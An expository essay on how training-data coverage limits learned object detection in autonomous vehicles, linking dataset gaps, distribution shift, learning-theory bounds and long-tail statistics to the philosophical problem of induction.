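# Inductive Reasoning in Learned Perception: How Training-Data Coverage Limits the Safety of Object Recognition in Autonomous Systems

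## How does a machine learn to recognise objects, and why is that induction?

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and many industrial robots have to recognise the things around them before they can act safely. Most of them rely on an object detector, a trained model that takes sensor data and returns the objects it finds, each with a position, a class (one of a fixed set of categories, such as car or pedestrian) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model learns from examples how to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post; nobody writes down the rule. Engineers collect the examples, people or other programs label them, and an optimisation procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The model then applies that rule to scenes that were not among the examples.

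That last step is an induction, and the machine's safety depends on it. Any robot that acts on learned perception has the same problem, whether it is a drone choosing a landing spot or a factory arm with a worker's hand in its path. Most of the public evidence comes from road vehicles, and so do most of the examples below.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a person steps off the kerb ahead of a car driving through a city at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The research cars used to record *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2020), a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, carried six cameras that each took 12 pictures a second. At that rate, the car travels 1.25 metres between frames. Each frame reaches the computer as a grid of 1600 by 900 pixels, about 1.4 million, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Nothing in the grid marks which pixels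 belong to the person and which to the road.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the classical sequence in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. A perception module classifies each object and puts a box around it, and a tracker links each new box to those in earlier frames to give the object a path and a speed. A prediction module forecasts where the object will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a trajectory that avoids the forecast positions, and the control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. In this design, every step after perception works from the list of detected objects. If the detector returns no box for a pedestrian, or classifies those pixels as road, the planner has no one to brake for. Engineers call this a false negative, or missed hazard, whereas braking for a harmless shadow is a false alarm.

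Autonomous cars can collect data with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records the colour and brightness of light, which the car needs to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar measures distances by timing the return of its own laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses the echoes of its own radio waves to measure the distance of objects and, from the Doppler shift, their speed towards or away from the car. Caesar and colleagues put the usual range of lidar at 50 to 150 metres and that of radar at 200 to 300 metres, though radar returns are sparser and locate objects less precisely. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) combines all three sensors so that lidar and radar can compensate when a camera's view is poor. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras.

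Much of the industry has been moving away from the modular design. In end-to-end learning, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, a single network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, and developers train all of it together. Tesla adopted this approach with version 12 of its driving software in 2024. Waymo also trains its model end to end, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* discusses this convergence. These systems still have distinct parts, however. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's network still produces explicit objects, partly because engineers can check them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic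 law. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), end-to-end systems in general keep their parts and are defined by training them together around the final driving behaviour.

An end-to-end network that imitates human drivers still learns by induction. It generalises from recorded driving, whereas the older detector generalised from boxes drawn on images. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about the approach, but they say that imitation leaves a network weak in rare situations because the relevant examples are sparse or absent. They look to a second stage of training to repair this, using rare events collected from the fleet or generated in simulation, though these events are also examples from which the network must generalise.

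### Training on labelled examples

People must first decide which kinds of object the machine should learn to find. Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving, deliberately favouring busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers and rare classes such as animals and ambulances. Annotators labelled two frames per second, drawing a box around every object of 23 classes and recording its position, size and heading. Labelling by hand is expensive, and Waymo now retrains its models on driving data categorised by automatic labelling programs.

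For the detection benchmark, the team then cut the 23 classes to ten by merging similar ones and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), children, construction workers and police officers became pedestrians, while animals, debris, strollers, wheelchairs, ambulances and police vehicles became "void". A detector built for the ten classes has no class for anything labelled "void", however clearly it appears in the images.

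Training itself is repetitive arithmetic. The detector is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. For each training frame it produces boxes and class scores, a loss function condenses the difference between these and the labels into one number, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the number. Over many passes through the data this drives down the average loss:

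R(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ the sensor data of example i, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the network's output and L the loss. For the class, L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1.

This average is a poor measure of danger. As the Bosch engineers Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a standard loss gives every example the same weight. Cross-entropy also does not distinguish harmless mistakes from lethal ones, so mistaking a person for road is penalised no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Rare objects barely affect the average either. The *data card nuScenes*, an online summary of the dataset's counts, lists 503 boxes for wheelchairs (0.04 per cent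 of all boxes) and 208,240 for adult pedestrians (17.86 per cent). A classifier that got every wheelchair wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 0.04 per cent. Developers can give extra weight to rare or dangerous cases, but only to those they have thought of.

The confidence score comes out of the same machinery. Many detectors compute it with a formula known as softmax, which takes the network's raw output z for each class and turns it into a share:

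pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for car, pedestrian and cyclist give scores of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Apart from rounding, the scores add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading a score as the probability that the answer is right, because the formula assumes that the list of classes is complete, and no list covers everything on a public road.

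Developers keep some data back to test whether the learned rule holds beyond the training examples. They fit the parameters on a training set, choose between versions with a validation set, and measure the final detector on a test set that was not used in either step. If neighbouring frames of one video appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well because the test frames are nearly identical to ones it was trained on. To avoid this, Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, keeps all images from each city in a single split.

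Even when the training and test sets share no examples, both depend on how the data was collected. In *nuScenes*, the training, validation and test sets have the same mix of countries, rain and night. An object that the drivers never encountered in Boston or Singapore is missing from all three, and no test score will reveal that it is missing.

### Why this is induction, and why engineers should care

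A deduction is an argument whose premises guarantee its conclusion. In a braking calculation, for example, if a car travelling at 15 metres per second slows by a constant 7.5 metres per second every second, it must stop after 15 metres. Induction draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. For example, the pedestrians in the training frames had certain features, so the next object with those features will be a pedestrian too. An inductive conclusion like this can be false even when all the premises are true.

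The examples also do not determine which rule to draw from them. Many rules agree on every frame in a finite set and disagree elsewhere, and the network's architecture and training procedure favour one of them. Abrecht and colleagues note the practical consequence that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research, explains how this affects safety engineering. It starts from the V model of development in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, writing requirements, then a design, then code. They work up the right arm by using each type of test to check the product against the corresponding document,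 so the process depends on having those documents.

A learned detector has no written requirements. Koopman and Wagner argue that every machine-learning method generalises from examples, so the training set acts as the system's requirements and the rule that emerges from training acts as its design. A reviewer can notice that a requirements document omits wheelchairs, but the same omission in a training set consists of frames that nobody recorded, and nobody can read it in the parameters of the learned rule. Koopman and Wagner say such systems lack "legibility". Testing on held-back data checks the detector against a second sample of the same unwritten requirements.

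The black swan example shows that no run of successes, however long, can prove a general rule. Europeans had seen only white swans until explorers found black ones in Australia, and a single black swan was enough to refute the claim that all swans are white. Similarly, a detector may have found every pedestrian so far and still miss the next one. We cannot infer from the length of its record alone how many kinds of exception it has yet to encounter.

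Suppose a training set contains very few wheelchair users. Walking on two legs may then be among the features that best separate pedestrians from everything else, and the model can learn the rule that pedestrians are things that walk on two legs. This rule is almost perfectly accurate on the training set, and equally accurate on a test set from the same streets. It still wrongly excludes wheelchair users, and developers may not discover this until the system fails to recognise one on a crossing.

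The annotation counts in *nuScenes* suggest that the example is realistic. Annotators labelled two frames per second for 20 seconds, so one person can account for 40 boxes, and the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 appearances. A detector trained on the dataset would not necessarily overlook a wheelchair user, and might well detect the seated person as a pedestrian. But the benchmark score would not show whether it did, because wheelchairs are in the void category.

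In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) set out to supply the missing examples. They recorded and labelled more than 28,000 images in nine categories, including pedestrians with canes, with walkers and in wheelchairs, and trained seven detectors on them. The best scored 49.5 out of 100 on mean average precision, which rises with the share of objects found and falls with wrong detections. Several categories differ only in who is pushing whom, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the person. The origin of the images is a more important limit. The volunteers were graduate students, none of whom used a mobility aid in daily life, and all the recordings come from one day in one Montréal parking lot. The dataset gives the induction a broader base, but a detector trained on it must still generalise from students acting a part to people who depend on these aids.

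The comparison with requirements has limits, because the loss function is itself a partial specification, as Abrecht and colleagues observe, and developers also define an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they build the system. Abrecht and colleagues also consider it an advantage that learning needs no explicit specification, since this makes it suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers who may spend years adding hand-written rules for rare situations without ever covering them all. Returning to deduction is therefore hardly an option for perception. Koopman and Wagner instead propose keeping the learned part and adding a run-time monitor built from conventional software.

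The black swan point also proves less than it may appear to, because it applies to all knowledge from experience, including the tyre grip assumed in the braking calculation, and people trust their lives to such knowledge every day. It does show that a good record is not sufficient without an argument that the new cases resemble the old ones.

### Two ways for the inference to fail

Some objects are rare in the training data or missing from it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which is missing from many detection datasets because nobody foresaw it. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The mistake matters because the system uses the label to predict how the rider will move. Moving pedestrians in *nuScenes* average 1.3 metres per second and bicycles 4, so a forecast based on walking pace could place a scooter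 rider well short of their actual position.

In other cases the training data contains thousands of examples of the object, but the object now looks different. Rain, low sun, a new camera model or an ageing sensor can alter the pixels even when the object itself hasn't changed. The *nuScenes* team tested three early detectors, whose average precision was 36 to 58 per cent lower on night scenes than on the whole validation set. Darkness alone can't explain all of that drop. The smallest drop, 36 per cent, was for a lidar detector, whose sensor supplies its own light, and the team notes that night scenes contain few objects and are harder for annotators to label.

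Engineers call both distribution shift, since in each the things a system meets in use differ, in frequency or in appearance, from those in its training data. Coverage is how far the data includes the objects, conditions and combinations that will turn up. Combinations are the hardest to cover. *X World* (2021), a paper on accessibility and computer vision by Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a wheelchair user crossing a junction at night in low visibility. Each element is uncommon, and the combination is far rarer. The paper describes people with disabilities as entirely absent from large datasets, which slightly overstates the case for *nuScenes*. About 11.6 per cent of the labelled frames in *nuScenes* show night scenes. If its wheelchair boxes were split between day and night in the same proportion as the frames, about 58 would come from night scenes, and those could all belong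 to two people.

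## When does success on past examples justify trust in new ones?

Suppose a self-driving car's detector finds 99 of every 100 pedestrians in its test images. This is a reason to trust the car only if the pedestrians on its future routes are like those in the test, which the test score cannot show. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether past examples can justify conclusions about new ones. Researchers can use learning theory, the mathematics of machine learning, to prove how closely a test score predicts performance on new images, but only if those images come from the same distribution as the test images, which is often not the case on public roads.

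### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

David Hume published the classic argument on this question in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs it with one of Hume's own examples. A person who has only ever eaten nourishing bread expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. This inference relies on what Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle, the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that pure reasoning can't prove the principle, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes its course. He argued that experience can't prove it either, because "it has held so far, so it will go on holding" is itself an inference from observed to unobserved cases.

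Hume thought people make such inferences out of custom or habit, and he did not tell them to stop. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame cannot help expecting heat when they see another. Much the same is true of a trained network. Training strengthens the link between certain patterns of pixels and the label "pedestrian", but it provides no reason why that link should hold on the next street.

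In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added that even if the future will resemble the past, we still have to decide in which respects. His example uses an invented word, "grue". *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) defines a thing as grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before the date is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two rules disagree about any emerald first observed from that date on.

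We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need a date to define "green". *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2003) argues that this perfect symmetry undermines the riddle it was meant to support, leaving the older problem that a past pattern can continue in many different ways.

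Training data without wheelchair users is consistent with both "pedestrians walk on two legs" and "pedestrians walk on two legs or sit in a wheelchair", so an engineer needs something other than the data to choose between them.

### What a test score guarantees

Learning theory begins by assuming a version of Hume's principle. Every scene a car could meet, paired with its correct label, has some fixed probability, and together these probabilities form a distribution. The theory assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the future cases all come independently from this one distribution. Nobody needs to know what the distribution is; lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe it as unknown but fixed. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the "only unverifiable assumption" he makes, and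 adds that all his results depend on it.

Under this assumption, testing a detector is like tossing a biased coin to find out how biased it is. Let p be the true error rate, meaning the share of mistakes over the whole distribution, and p̂ the share of mistakes on n test images. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, derive the link between them from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities:

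P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the test result is off by ε or more. Set the right side equal to δ, the risk of a misleading test that the engineers are willing to run, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 test images and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 95 per cent confidence, a detector that was wrong on 2 per cent of the test images therefore has a true error rate of at most about 3.4 per cent. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

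This answers Hume only in part. Henderson describes philosophers who try to escape Hume's dilemma by proving that an inductive conclusion is probable rather than certain. Hoeffding's inequality is such a proof, and it gets from its assumption to its conclusion by deduction alone. But the assumption is a claim about the world that only experience can support, so justifying it requires the circular reasoning Hume described.

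The guarantee also holds only for one fixed detector, which the developers must choose without looking at the test images. If they try 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, Bloch and colleagues' formula for a choice among m candidates adds ln m to the numerator, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points, which is still tolerable. But training is a choice among every possible setting of the parameters. For a network with ten million 32-bit parameters, the same formula applied to 10,000 training images gives a margin of more than 10,000 percentage points. A margin that large guarantees nothing, so developers need a separate test set.

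The assumption of independence is also harder to justify for driving data. Langford considers it a reasonable approximation for weather forecasts if the days are far enough apart, but successive video frames are close together. Suppose the 10,000 images come from 250 clips of 40 frames each, as they would in *nuScenes*. In the worst case, the detector is right on every frame of a clip or wrong on every frame, so the test amounts to 250 independent trials and the margin is 8.6 points.

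Most important for safety, the guarantee applies to average performance, which rare objects barely affect. If wheelchair users are as rare as wheelchair boxes in *nuScenes*, a test of 10,000 cases includes about four of them, and missing all four changes the measured error rate by only 0.04 points, well within the margin of 1.4 points. Finding all four is also weak evidence of reliability, because a detector that misses 52 per cent of wheelchair users will still find four out of four about one time in twenty. To measure the miss rate for this group to within 1.4 points, the engineers would need 10,000 independent examples of it, which would require about 25 million randomly sampled cases. They can instead look for wheelchair users specifically, but this approach only works for groups they have thought to test.

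### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

A learning program's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some rules over others. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no inductive bias is right for every conceivable world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorems by classifying bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features, and the same reasoning applies to objects on a road. If each object is tall or short, moving or still, and shiny or dull, there are eight kinds of object. Each kind is either dangerous or harmless, and the training data gives the right label for six of them. The other two may both be dangerous, both be harmless, or be one of each in either order, which leaves four possible worlds. Whatever a program guesses about these two kinds, it will be right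 about both in one world, right about only one in two worlds, and wrong about both in one world. If the four worlds are equally likely, every program scores 50 per cent on average on the two missing kinds, including one that guesses at random.

Wolpert concluded from such results that developers, who normally keep the version of a model that did best on validation data, have no more formal justification for this than for keeping the one that did worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends entirely on treating the possible worlds as equally likely. That assumption implies that the six known kinds carry no information about the other two, which makes learning impossible from the start. They argue that Wolpert gives no good reason for the assumption. They do accept the weaker claim that, for any method that goes from data alone to a rule, there is some situation in which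 it does badly and another method does well.

There is evidence that real data is easier to learn from than random data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by the length of the shortest program that can reproduce a set of data (its Kolmogorov complexity). Random data hardly ever has a short description, since at most one in 524,288 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But the team used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections far below the length that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for vision, which learned from them even though the tables have no spatial structure. Networks therefore have a general tendency to learn simple rules, and such rules fit much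 of the data found in the world.

This explains why learning can work, but it leaves two gaps. First, the evidence that the world is structured comes from datasets people have already collected, and extending it to the next one is another induction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the assumption behind machine learning is close to Hume's uniformity of nature. Second, Goldblum and colleagues' results concern whether a problem is learnable, which they distinguish from how a model behaves on inputs from outside its training distribution. A self-driving car has to deal with both.

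Sterkenburg and Grünwald side with philosophers who ask for local reasons to justify induction. These philosophers reject the idea, shared by Hume's argument and the debate about Wolpert's theorems, that induction needs a general guarantee that the world is regular. Many standard learning methods take as input both data and a model, which is the set of rules under consideration. Learning theory can show that such a method does well relative to its model, but whether the model suits a problem depends on the details of that problem. Engineers building a self-driving car therefore have to give reasons why their training images and network suit the streets where the car will drive, but they don't have to prove that nature is uniform.

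### When training and use differ

*Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) points out that the classical results of learning theory all assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and that many applications violate this assumption. It can fail in several ways on the road.

In covariate shift, the scenes change but the correct label for any given scene does not. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a vehicle trained only on data from sunny days that then has to drive in rain. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian", even though the pixels are unlike those in the training data.

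In label shift, each class looks the same as before but some classes become more or less common. For example, a blurred shape might be equally typical of cyclists and pedestrians. In a suburb with one cyclist for every 20 pedestrians, the shape has about a 5 per cent chance of being a cyclist. In a city with equal numbers of both, the chance is 50 per cent, so a detector that learned the suburb's proportions will classify too many of these shapes as pedestrians.

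In concept shift, the correct label for the same scene changes. Suppose a city turns its red-painted bus lanes into bike lanes. The lanes look the same as they did in the training data, but the label "bus lane" is now wrong.

These can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the answer depends on how much of the scene the model receives. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". If the model's input includes only the sign and the hand, this looks like concept shift, because the same image has two right answers. A wider view that includes the foot of the pole and the worker's vest removes the contradiction and leaves an unfamiliar combination of familiar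 things.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a bound on how far a model trained in one place can fall short of the best achievable result in another. The bound has separate terms for the limited number of training examples, for covariate shift and for concept shift (which Tian calls posterior drift). Only the first term shrinks as the training set grows, so recording another million frames from the same sunny streets would not change the other two.

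### The Ben-David bound

The best-known result of this type is the Ben-David bound, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) states it in this form, apart from the notation:

error in use ≤ error in training domain + ½ · d + λ

A domain here is a distribution of scenes, such as daytime streets in Boston. An ordinary test estimates the error in the training domain.

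The divergence d measures how much more often two rules can disagree in one domain than in the other. Half of d is the largest such difference between the domains for any pair of rules the model can represent. (*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) includes the half in its definition of the divergence, so the factor does not appear in its version of the bound.) If wheelchair users make up 0.04 per cent of cases in training and 5 per cent outside a rehabilitation hospital, the two rules about pedestrians disagree at those same rates, so half of d is at least 4.96 percentage points.

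The last term, λ, is the lowest total any single rule can achieve when its error rates in the two domains are added together. If λ is large, no rule does well in both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's conclusion that in this case there is no hope of finding a good model by training only on the original domain. For example, the reassigned bus lanes look the same before and after the change, so a model that relies on appearance must get them wrong in one domain or the other.

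If the training error is 2 per cent, half the divergence is 10 points and λ is 3 per cent, the bound limits the error in use to 15 per cent. Such numbers are hard to obtain for a real detector. The divergence involves a search for the worst pair among all the rules that a network can represent, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that this makes it hard to estimate in practice. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* does use a method for computing it from samples. However, such a method still needs samples from the place of use, and for a vehicle this includes conditions that have not yet occurred, such as next winter's.

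The bound may still be useless for a powerful network. Suppose the network can tell night from day by brightness. Then it can represent a rule that always answers "no pedestrian" and another that answers "pedestrian" in every night image and "no pedestrian" in every day image. The two rules agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, so half the divergence is 100 percentage points, and the bound allows the detector to be wrong on every night image. The early *nuScenes* detectors did much worse at night, but they were far from failing every time. In such a case the bound is valid but gives almost no information about the size of the problem.

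*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) explains that nobody can estimate a term like λ without labels from the domain of use, so people who apply the theory usually assume that it is small. Once engineers have enough labelled images from the new domain, they can measure the detector's error there directly and use Hoeffding's inequality to get a much tighter bound on that error. The Ben-David bound is therefore mainly useful for identifying what someone must assume when a company tests in one city and launches in another.

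### The people in yellow jackets

A detector can fail in a new domain because of shortcut learning, in which the model relies on a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but has no necessary connection to it.

Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, and so hardly any yellow raincoats or high-visibility vests. Bright yellow things in such data are mostly road signs, and Koopman describes the resulting rule as "anything yellow must be a road sign".

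Nothing in the training procedure would discourage such a rule. Colour is easy to extract from an image, and if yellow nearly always means a sign, using it lowers the average loss. Goldblum and colleagues attribute much of machine learning's success to a preference for simple rules, but that preference can reduce safety here, because "yellow means sign" is simpler than a description of the human body under different kinds of clothing. A model that used the shortcut would also score well on a test set from the same sunny streets. The rule fails for road workers and for children in raincoats, who often wear yellow so that drivers will see them.

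The evidence for this case is thin. Koopman mentions it in a footnote, qualifies it with "apparently", and gives neither detection rates nor the system's name. A controlled test could establish the cause, but only if engineers already suspected the colour. They would photograph the same people in the same poses and places, once in yellow jackets and once in grey ones, and compare how often the detector finds them. If only the jacket differs, a lower detection rate for yellow must come from the jacket. They could then add yellow clothing to the training data and see whether the difference disappears.

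### Cummings's case for top-down reasoning

A person who has never seen a yellow raincoat can still recognise a child wearing one. Cummings thinks this points to something learning systems lack. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from what the senses deliver, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the senses leave out. When snow hides part of a lane marking or a branch hides part of a stop sign, a driver sees the visible parts from the bottom up and infers the rest from the top down.

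Cummings arranges driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying in a lane is a skill, and a learned system does it well with good sensors and clear markings. Stopping at a stop sign means applying a rule. Recognising a half-hidden sign takes knowledge, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expertise. She claims that machine learning handles the less uncertain tasks but fundamentally lacks what the more uncertain ones require. Engineers can add training images of half-hidden signs, but she doubts that this approach is practical in general, because each new sensor or condition requires another round of data collection. She concludes that any safety-critical system needs both kinds of reasoning.

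It is hard to draw this division sharply, because people learn from examples too. Cummings herself says that they fill in missing information from experience. A driver knows where the lane runs under the snow because they have seen many lanes and a lot of snow, and Hume would have called their confidence a habit. Koopman agrees that "Humans have edge cases too", but he sees a difference in how people cope with them. He says people have a robust model of the world that lets them extrapolate, and they often notice that something feels wrong and slow down while they work out what it is. On this view, the human advantage is broader experience and the ability to recognise its limits. Both are matters of degree, which makes "fundamentally" hard to defend, although the degree may be what matters for safety.

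One of Cummings's examples supports her less than she suggests. A lorry driver was backing up slowly, expecting a driverless shuttle to make room, and the two vehicles collided. She attributes the crash to the shuttle's inability to understand the driver's intentions. But she also says that the shuttle had no rules for the situation and could not drive in reverse, and neither is a limit on what a machine can learn from examples.

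Larger models trained on far more than street scenes may also acquire some of the missing knowledge. Engineers can train a network to fill gaps from their surroundings, for instance by covering parts of an image and having it predict what is underneath. Part of Cummings's 2021 evidence comes from a 2018 paper, which reported that learning systems had failed to recognise or create visual illusions. Failures of the systems of that time cannot show that learning itself is incapable of more. But the optimistic view also needs evidence from the road. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger versions of the language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences more strongly than smaller ones did. A model's size can therefore change which patterns it favours, but a result about number sequences is weak evidence that a larger model could locate a lane under snow.

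Cummings maintains her position in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), where she objects that a language model gives different answers to the same question and argues that this unpredictability is a reason to keep such models away from weapons and nuclear reactors. This variation comes largely from a step that deliberately picks among likely words at random. A detector does not need that step, so the objection does not apply directly to perception. In a test also described in the interview, her team drove several recent car models towards an inflatable pedestrian at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), about 200 times in total. One driver-assistance system, whose name and detection rate are not reported in the interview, could not reliably detect the dummy. If the result holds up, it is worrying for a different reason than her theory suggests, because detecting a human figure on a test track should take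 very little top-down reasoning.

Koopman judged in 2026 that machine learning has no common sense and is uneven at best at faking it. A model that sometimes infers the hidden half of a stop sign is more useful than one that never does, but a safety engineer has to know when it will succeed, which requires testing it on a representative sample of half-hidden signs.

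## How much of the world can training data cover, and does more data close the gap?

Engineers can't list every way a stop sign can be half hidden, so they usually record more driving. How well this works depends on how much of the world the existing recordings miss and how quickly that gap shrinks as more are added. Statistical methods can estimate both, though driving data only partly meets the assumptions behind these methods.

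### What makes something an edge case

Koopman defines an edge case for a learned system as anything that is under-represented in the training data or missing from it, whether or not it is rare in the world. He thinks the usual test, whether a situation seems strange to people, is the wrong one for these systems. A company that records only in winter may have no ice-cream vans in its data, so an ice-cream van would be an edge case for its cars in July.

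Some edge cases are rare objects, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations requiring drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Few training sets will include one. Other edge cases are rare conditions. If a team has recorded many dry roads and many wet ones, a frozen road lies far outside both groups, so the model has nothing to extrapolate from. A damp road lies between them, and the model may treat it arbitrarily as fully dry or fully wet.

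Rare combinations of common things are harder to notice, because an inventory of the training data would include every component. Koopman gives the example of two stop signs, one fixed in the ground and one held by a construction worker. Any serious driving dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. He also lists variants found around schools. A hand-held stop paddle means "stop" only when someone holds it out, not when it hangs at their side. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. A pupil might even have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

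Combinations of features also become rare quickly as features are added. A situation that requires five independent features, each present in one scene out of 20, will occur in one scene out of 3.2 million. Real features are often linked (umbrellas come with rain), so some combinations are more common than this and others are rarer.

Koopman claims that any mistake by a self-driving car with working equipment is by definition an edge case. Under that definition, no mistake could count as evidence against a lack of data, so calling a mistake an edge case doesn't explain why it happened. Showing that a car failed for lack of data requires counting the relevant training examples, or adding more of them and seeing whether the fault goes away.

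### Estimating what the data has missed

Suppose a team labels a million objects and sorts them into kinds much finer than a detector's classes, such as mobile cranes, horse-drawn carriages and pedal-powered bars. How likely is it that the next object will be of a kind the team has never seen? Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems like this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In the Good-Turing estimate,

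P(next object is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of objects in the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once. If 500 of the kinds occur once, the chance is about 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000.

The reason is that an object picked at random from the sample has a 500-in-a-million chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 999,999. The next object on the road has almost the same chance of being new to someone who has seen the full million, provided that all the objects come independently from the same distribution.

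If a car passes 1,000 separate objects an hour, a chance of 1 in 2,000 means that it meets a new kind about every two hours. Most of these will be harmless. One example is rarely enough to learn from either, and the same reasoning applies to kinds with a single example. The chance that the next object belongs to one of them is about 2·N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that occur exactly twice. With 300 such kinds, this adds another 600 in a million. About one object in 900 would then belong to a kind with at most one example in the training data.

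Driving data can make the estimate of the unseen share far too low. A single parked crane could account for 40 boxes in *nuScenes*, so a team has to count separate encounters instead of boxes. If a large dataset is sorted into only 23 broad classes, it may have no class that occurs just once, and the estimate would be zero. A sample from Boston can also only be used to estimate the unseen share for Boston.

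The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm the unseen kinds could do. Koopman compares severe crashes to an inverse lottery. The chance of winning the Powerball jackpot is 1 in 292,201,338, so a sample of a million tickets has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a winner. An estimate of payouts from that sample would almost certainly leave out the jackpot. Similarly, an unseen share of 1 in 2,000 could be mostly garden statues, or it could include a kind of road user that the car will hit.

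### Why the shape of the tail matters

A few kinds of object on the street are very common, and a very large number are each rare, so more data does not close the gap quickly. If there were instead 1,000 equally common kinds, the expected unseen share would be about 0.005 per cent after 10,000 objects.

A simple model of such a long tail ranks the kinds from the commonest down and gives the k-th one the frequency

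pₖ = C · k^(−a)

Here C is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1, and a is a number greater than 1. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. A sample of n objects will probably include a kind whose expected count, n·pₖ, is more than about 1. It therefore covers the kinds up to roughly rank K = (C·n)^(1/a) and misses most of those beyond. Adding up the frequencies beyond K gives

unseen share ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

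When a = 2, the unseen share is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so ten times the data reduces it to 32 per cent of its original value. When a = 1.25, the unseen share is proportional to the sample size raised to the power −0.2, so ten times the data reduces it only to 63 per cent.

| Tail exponent a | Unseen share removed by ten times the data | Data needed to cut the unseen share to a tenth |
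|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 54% | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 37% | 100,000 times as much |

The team with a million objects and an unseen share of 1 in 2,000 would need 100 million objects to reach 1 in 20,000 if a = 2, and 100 billion if a = 1.25.

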